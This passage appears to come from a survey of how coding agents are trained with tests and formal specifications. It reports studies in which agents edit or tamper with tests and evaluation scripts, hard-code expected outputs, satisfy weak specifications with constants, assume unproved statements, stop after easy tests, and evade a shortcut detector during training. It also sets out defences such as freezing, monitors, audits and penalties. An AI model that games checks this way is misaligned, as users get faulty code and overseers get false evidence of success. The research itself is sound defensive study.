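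A computer runs this version on cases fixed before the model begins. The right outputs come from a reference solution, and the negative cases contain invalid inputs or wrong outputs. Language models then check the specification for faults that the cases might miss. One fault is a postcondition that merely restates an algorithm, for example by requiring the output to equal whatever a certain procedure computes. Such a specification can be perfectly strict, but it repeats any mistake in the procedure.

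A specification that restated an algorithm could pass all the cases, so a partial-credit reward that rose with each stage would have ranked it above an attempt that failed some of them. Wang and colleagues gave such a specification 0.1, below the 0.2 for an attempt that failed when the tests ran. They replayed the training data and found that a value of 0.3 would have encouraged restated algorithms whenever no attempt in a group fully succeeded.

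On 300 held-out problems, the trained 27-billion-parameter model wrote an acceptable specification on 65.7% of single attempts, up from 4.5% before any of this training. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.7%. On Verina, a benchmark of 189 hand-curated problems, the trained model passed on 84.5% of single attempts when given only the problem description. This is encouraging because new requests come without test cases.

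Some accepted specifications are still wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications from their trained models and found errors in ten, all in the part that defines valid inputs. Such errors are serious if the specification will be used to reward code, because the program can do anything on inputs that the specification wrongly excludes. The method also needs reference solutions during training, like the methods that train test writers. It makes a model better at formalising new requests but does not provide a way to check the resulting specifications.

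### Specifications without a request

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, by Wilf and colleagues, a *proposer* invents specifications in Verus and a *solver* tries to write programs that satisfy them. The specifications don't have to match a request, because there isn't one. The aim is to give the solver more practice than existing specifications allow.

In each round, the solver makes ten attempts at every specification, and the verifier checks them. The researchers then fine-tune the solver's original model on verified programs, using at most one per specification. They do not penalise failures, because the verifier may have rejected a correct program.

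The solver's results also guide the proposer. If $r$ is the share of the ten attempts that verify, the specification gets one of four labels:

$$\text{easy: } r \ge 0.8, \qquad \text{medium: } 0.2 \le r < 0.8, \qquad \text{hard: } 0 < r < 0.2, \qquad \text{impossible: } r = 0 .$$

The proposer's prompt contains three specifications from each difficulty level and asks for a new one at a chosen level. The researchers request equal numbers of new specifications at all four levels. They never train the proposer on a reward, so training gives it no incentive to make the solver's work easy.

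The labels give only loose control over difficulty. The solver's average pass rate was 55% when the prompt asked for easy specifications, 45% for medium and 36% for hard, but results varied widely within each level. The table shows how changes to the method affected the solver's performance, averaged over three benchmarks and over results with one, five and ten attempts.

| Version | Average share of problems solved |
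|---|---|
| Full method | 43.31% |
| Requests only hard specifications | 41.66% |
| No difficulty labels in the prompt | 40.87% |
| Requests only easy specifications | 40.13% |
| Trains on programs without verifying them | 27.90% |

Asking only for easy specifications lowered performance by about three percentage points, while training on unverified programs lowered it by more than fifteen. The solver started from 274 specifications in one dataset. After the extra practice, it produced verified programs in 25.25% of single attempts at a separate set of MBPP exercises, compared with 10.99% for a solver trained only on the original specifications.

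The filter on new specifications checks only that they are well formed, so `ensures true` would pass. The solver would succeed on every attempt, so the specification would be labeled "easy" and one trivial program would enter the training data. This would waste some computing time and a training example, but it wouldn't misrepresent what anyone wanted, because the specification is the whole problem.

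In the two-stage task, the specification stands in for the user's request. If an agent specifies a clinic's booking system but forgets to forbid booking two patients in the same slot, a program that double-books can still pass verification, and the clinic receives it with a proof that it meets the specification.

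## What the implementation stage can still exploit

Suppose the clinic's specification forbids double-booking, or the agent's tests are valid, correct and demanding. The agent must then write a program that satisfies the specification or passes the tests, but it can still earn the reward without doing the work. MONA doesn't prevent this, because these shortcuts take only one step.

### What freezing prevents

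A developer *freezes* the output of the test-writing stage by storing a copy that the agent cannot change and scoring the program against that copy. The agent may still read the copy.

| Shortcut | Example | Does freezing prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Deleting a test that the program fails | Yes |
| Hard-coding expected outputs | Returning [1, 2, 3] whenever the input is [3, 1, 2], without sorting | No |
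| Using a gap in a weak specification | Always returning 0 when the specification asks only for a non-negative number | No |
| Changing the specification | Deleting a postcondition that the program violates | Yes |
| Assuming what should be proved | Telling the verifier to accept a statement without proof | No |

The frozen copy has to include the script that runs the tests. *The Verification Horizon*, a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, found that agents repairing real software tampered with the tests in 3.7% of training runs and with the evaluation scripts in 8.3%. Runs with tampering passed less often than average, perhaps because the team had already closed some known loopholes, or because agents tampered more on problems they could not solve.

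Freezing the tests also preserves any mistakes in them. If a frozen test expects the wrong output, a correct implementation fails it, and hard-coding that output becomes the easiest way to earn the reward.

### Editable and read-only tests

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) compared editable tests with frozen ones. The open model Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve each competition problem and saw its test results between turns. In one version it could edit both the program and the test file, and in the other it could edit only the program. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the final files contained a shortcut. A shortcut counted as a successful exploit if the program passed the visible tests but failed at least one of twelve hidden ones.

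| Test file | Prompt | Attempts | Took a shortcut | Successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | Pass "by any means necessary" | 15,200 | 16.3% | 2.2% |
| Read-only | The same, and hard-coding counts as success | 25,352 | 21.6% | 17.0% |
| Editable | Neutral | 3,040 | 19.5% | – |
| Read-only | Neutral | 4,000 | 0.9% | – |

The second row is weak evidence of how often agents cheat unprompted, because the prompt expressly allowed hard-coding. The neutral prompts are better evidence. With editable tests, 570 of the 593 shortcuts involved editing the tests, and only 23 attempts (0.8%) used another shortcut such as hard-coding. With read-only tests, 0.9% of attempts used any shortcut. Freezing the tests removed the most common shortcut, and the model rarely turned to hard-coding instead. The two versions used different problems, so the comparison is approximate.

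These rates come from a model that had not yet been trained on the reward. When Jiang and colleagues trained it with GRPO to pass the visible tests, 82% to 91% of its passing solutions to new problems were shortcuts. A low rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate afterwards.

### Finding hard-coded answers

One way to detect hard-coding is to run the program on tests the agent has not seen. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared this with asking a language model to read the program. They used 154 hard competition problems and gave each agent a folder with the problem, a program template, the test cases and the script that ran them. The agent could edit every file. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

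Three commercial coding agents (Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro) hard-coded answers in 4 of 435 attempts on the 145 problems with sound tests. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem, the agents did so in 9 of 27 attempts. One of those problems asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For one input, every pair (A, 1) with a positive A is right, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). The sample of faulty problems is small, but the contrast supports the worry about freezing tests that nobody has checked.

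Held-out tests did not reliably detect reward hacks. Of the fourteen solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were reward hacks, three used heuristics that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Held-out tests also missed three heuristic programs by Claude Code, which passed every test. Another of its heuristic programs searched all the possibilities for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, because 0 was probably the usual answer. Held-out tests drawn at random from the same suite tend to share its gaps, so they may not expose such a program.

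The language model judges did better, although they saw only the problem and the final program. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Adding held-out tests to a judge helped little. But the comparison covered 308 programs with only 12 confirmed hacks. People mainly reviewed programs that some detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would not appear in the count. The programs were also short competition solutions, which are easier to read than a large project.

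### Hidden tests that combine features

Hidden tests reveal more when they check something the visible tests do not. In *SpecBench*, they check combinations of features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both suites. The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

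Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Program length explains only part of the variation in the largest gaps ($R^2 = 0.21$). Giving agents more steps did not reliably close the gap.

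The worst case was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table and returned stored answers. The average task has 59 visible tests and a reference program of 19,500 lines, so memorising the answers can take much less work than writing the program. A length penalty like the one in the DeepMind experiment could favour memorising.

*SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make the features work together has written a faulty program without cheating. The distinction may not matter much to a developer choosing a reward, though, because the faulty program and one that cheats both pass all the visible tests.

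### Which rewards resist exploitation

*The Verification Horizon* compares rewards by whether they use few enough resources for training, how much of the user's intention they capture, and whether they remain reliable when a model optimises against them.

| Reward | Cheap enough for training | Captures the intention | Resists exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a thin layer of it | Fairly well |
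| Language model judge | Yes | Well | Poorly, as the trained model improves |
| Expert human review | No | Well | Well |

The weakness in the second row appeared when a judge scored web pages by their source code and screenshots, and the trained model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser did not have this problem. The team also used feedback from professional programmers, which reflects what users want but is mostly uninformative. After the opening request, 76.6% of user messages were neutral about the agent's work and only 3.5% were positive. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep improving the checks.

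For software repair, the team kept the tests as the reward and added a monitor. It checks each run's commands, network use and file changes for suspicious patterns, such as searching for the published fix, and training penalises runs that match. A reviewing agent regularly examines new runs and adds any new tricks to the list of patterns. The table gives averages over three sets of software issues.

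| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the total would choose the model trained without the monitor. But the monitor both penalised and counted shortcuts, so any trick missing from its list would make the model trained with the monitor appear to take fewer shortcuts than it did.

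Jiang and colleagues tried a penalty based on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing code. A small classifier turns these into a score $\psi$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the attempt is to contain a shortcut. The reward is

$$R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. A shortcut that passes and that the classifier recognises with certainty earns $1-\lambda$, while an honest failure earns about 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the shortcut still earns 0.5, and 81% of passing solutions were shortcuts. With $\lambda = 1$ the two tie, and the share was 30%. Weights of 2 and 10 brought it down to between 1% and 5%. They also raised the share of all attempts that passed honestly from between 5% and 8% to between 27% and 32%.

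A detector that works before training may fail once training penalises what it detects. The researchers also tried a classifier based on the words in the final files. At first it separated shortcuts from honest solutions well, but after 240 training steps it missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its shortcuts. Shortcuts made up 46% of its passing solutions in training.

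### Stopping after a few easy tests

An agent can also write easy tests for its own use during the implementation stage, even if those tests do not affect its reward. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guessed which tests an evaluation would run, wrote a couple of easy ones and declared the task finished when those passed. They left edge cases untested and requirements unmet, though they did not edit tests or hard-code answers. Fu thinks the agents were doing just enough to satisfy the grader they imagined, and reports that forcing them to continue, or training them on better examples, helped considerably. The note contains no measurements, only one researcher's observations.

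*The Verification Horizon* describes similar behavior in an agent that was not testing its own code. The Qwen team asked a model to evaluate whole software projects written by other models. It often read the code without running it, and when it did write tests, they were often too simple or too few to reveal real bugs. Sometimes it repaired the code before scoring it, or excused failures. The report gives no figures for how often this happened, but it shows that models may write weak tests even when passing them brings no reward.

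Revising the evaluator's prompt improved its choices up to a point. The evaluator had to pick the best of up to four versions of a project, and the team checked its choices against the project's original tests. Across four revisions of the prompt, the share of correct choices rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth revision with more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%.

A simple partial remedy for early stopping is to continue the run until the program passes the frozen tests or the budget runs out. This would prevent an agent from finishing after passing only two easy tests, but it would also give the agent more incentive to hard-code answers to the frozen ones.

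### Constants that satisfy a specification

An agent cannot satisfy a formal specification by memorising a few inputs, because the proof must cover every input. But it can exploit a weak specification that somebody else wrote. Gabor and colleagues recall an early example from GenProg, a program that repaired software by simulated evolution. When asked to sort a list, it returned an empty list, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order.

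Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows this happening in reinforcement learning. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for existing specifications. The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, which looked like rapid progress. Tan then read the model's answers to five of those problems. One, called Cowbell Packing, had this postcondition:

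`ensures result >= 0`

The model's whole program was `result := 0`. The verifier correctly accepted it, since zero is not negative, but the program did not solve the problem.

In another problem, the specification required the result to equal the output of a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, which already contained the right formula. The model just called the helper. This is less harmful to a user, who still gets the right answer, but it teaches the model little about writing programs. Both shortcuts occurred among the five problems, but five is too few to tell how much of the increase in reward they explain.

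Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks on difficulty, how well the specification matched the request, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Only 1,149 of 2,334 tasks passed the filter, though it rejected some just for being too easy. On the filtered tasks, the average reward on held-out problems began at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The lower scores probably measure the model's ability more accurately.

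A later version used a 30-billion-parameter model, allowed up to four attempts with feedback from the verifier, and gave a reward of −0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing the proof. The share of held-out problems solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1% during training. Tan changed the model, the number of attempts and the reward together, so the result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

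### Counting obligations before the run

With a pass-or-fail reward for proofs, the model also learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt fails, even if one was a single step from success. Partial credit would help, but the agent might collect it by proving trivial statements. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward designed to avoid this.

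A verifier breaks the question of whether a program meets its specification into smaller statements called proof obligations. Some concern postconditions, for example, while others concern safety, such as never reading past the end of an array. Ma and colleagues count the obligations in each category before the agent starts. If the count for category $c$ is $N_c$ and the agent's program leaves $e_c$ of them unproved, its score for that category is

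$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c - e_c)}{N_c}.$$

The overall score is a weighted average over the categories that the task uses:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

For writing code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has two postcondition and two safety obligations, and the program fails only one postcondition. Then $\Omega = (1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1)/1.5$, or about 0.67.

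If the score were the share of all obligations proved, the agent could raise it from 3 out of 4 to 11 out of 12 by adding eight loop invariants that are just `true`. Under the fixed count, the extra invariants don't raise the score.

### An audit that outranks the verifier

The agent might still change the specification or assume what it should prove, so Ma and colleagues add two checks. One extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. New formatting is allowed, but weakening, strengthening, adding or removing a clause is not. The other looks for instructions that make the verifier accept something without proof. The score for a submission is

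$$s = \Omega - \mathbf{1}[\text{specification altered}] - 3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{proof assumed}] + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{verified, both checks passed}].$$

This puts the possible outcomes in a fixed order:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed proof | −2 or less |

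An agent that cannot finish a proof therefore does better by submitting an honest partial one than by cheating. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. With training, the rate fell to almost zero for the largest model.

One run shows why the penalty for assuming a proof is so severe. The agent worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy, then added an unproved assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. After the audit rejected it, the agent considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. As with the faulty tests in *EVILGENIE*, the agent cheated when honest success was impossible.

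Comparing the specification with a frozen copy catches any change to its clauses. The search for assumptions is weaker because it relies on a list of forbidden constructs and can miss an assumption introduced by a construct that nobody thought to list.

### Better proofs and repository patches

Ma and colleagues tested the reward on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The agent had to write both the program and its proof in one task, and only the missing parts of a proof in the other. The table gives the share of held-out tasks that a 35-billion-parameter model completed.

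| Training | Program and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Reward based on obligations | 93.5% | 76.7% |

Partial credit made a large difference when the agent also had to write the program, but very little when it only had to complete a proof. The pass-or-fail reward also gave no credit for altered specifications or assumed proofs, so the comparison measures the benefit of partial credit more than that of the audit. The 93.5% result includes help from a second model trained to complete proofs. Without that model, the result was 88.7%. The researchers also chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same held-out tasks, which probably makes all the trained results slightly too high.

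They then tested whether proofs would help agents fix real software. For each issue in a Python project, the agent had to submit a patch and a separate verified program that modelled the required behaviour. The scoring system ran the project's own tests, which the agent never saw, on a fresh copy of the project and ignored any changes the agent had made to test files. Over training, the share of 109 held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without the second model's help, it went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically significant trend. The verifier checked only the separate program, so the hidden tests were still the evidence that the patch worked.

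In all these experiments, the agent was given a specification it did not write. The audit by Ma and colleagues would protect a vacuous specification from later changes just as well as a demanding one.
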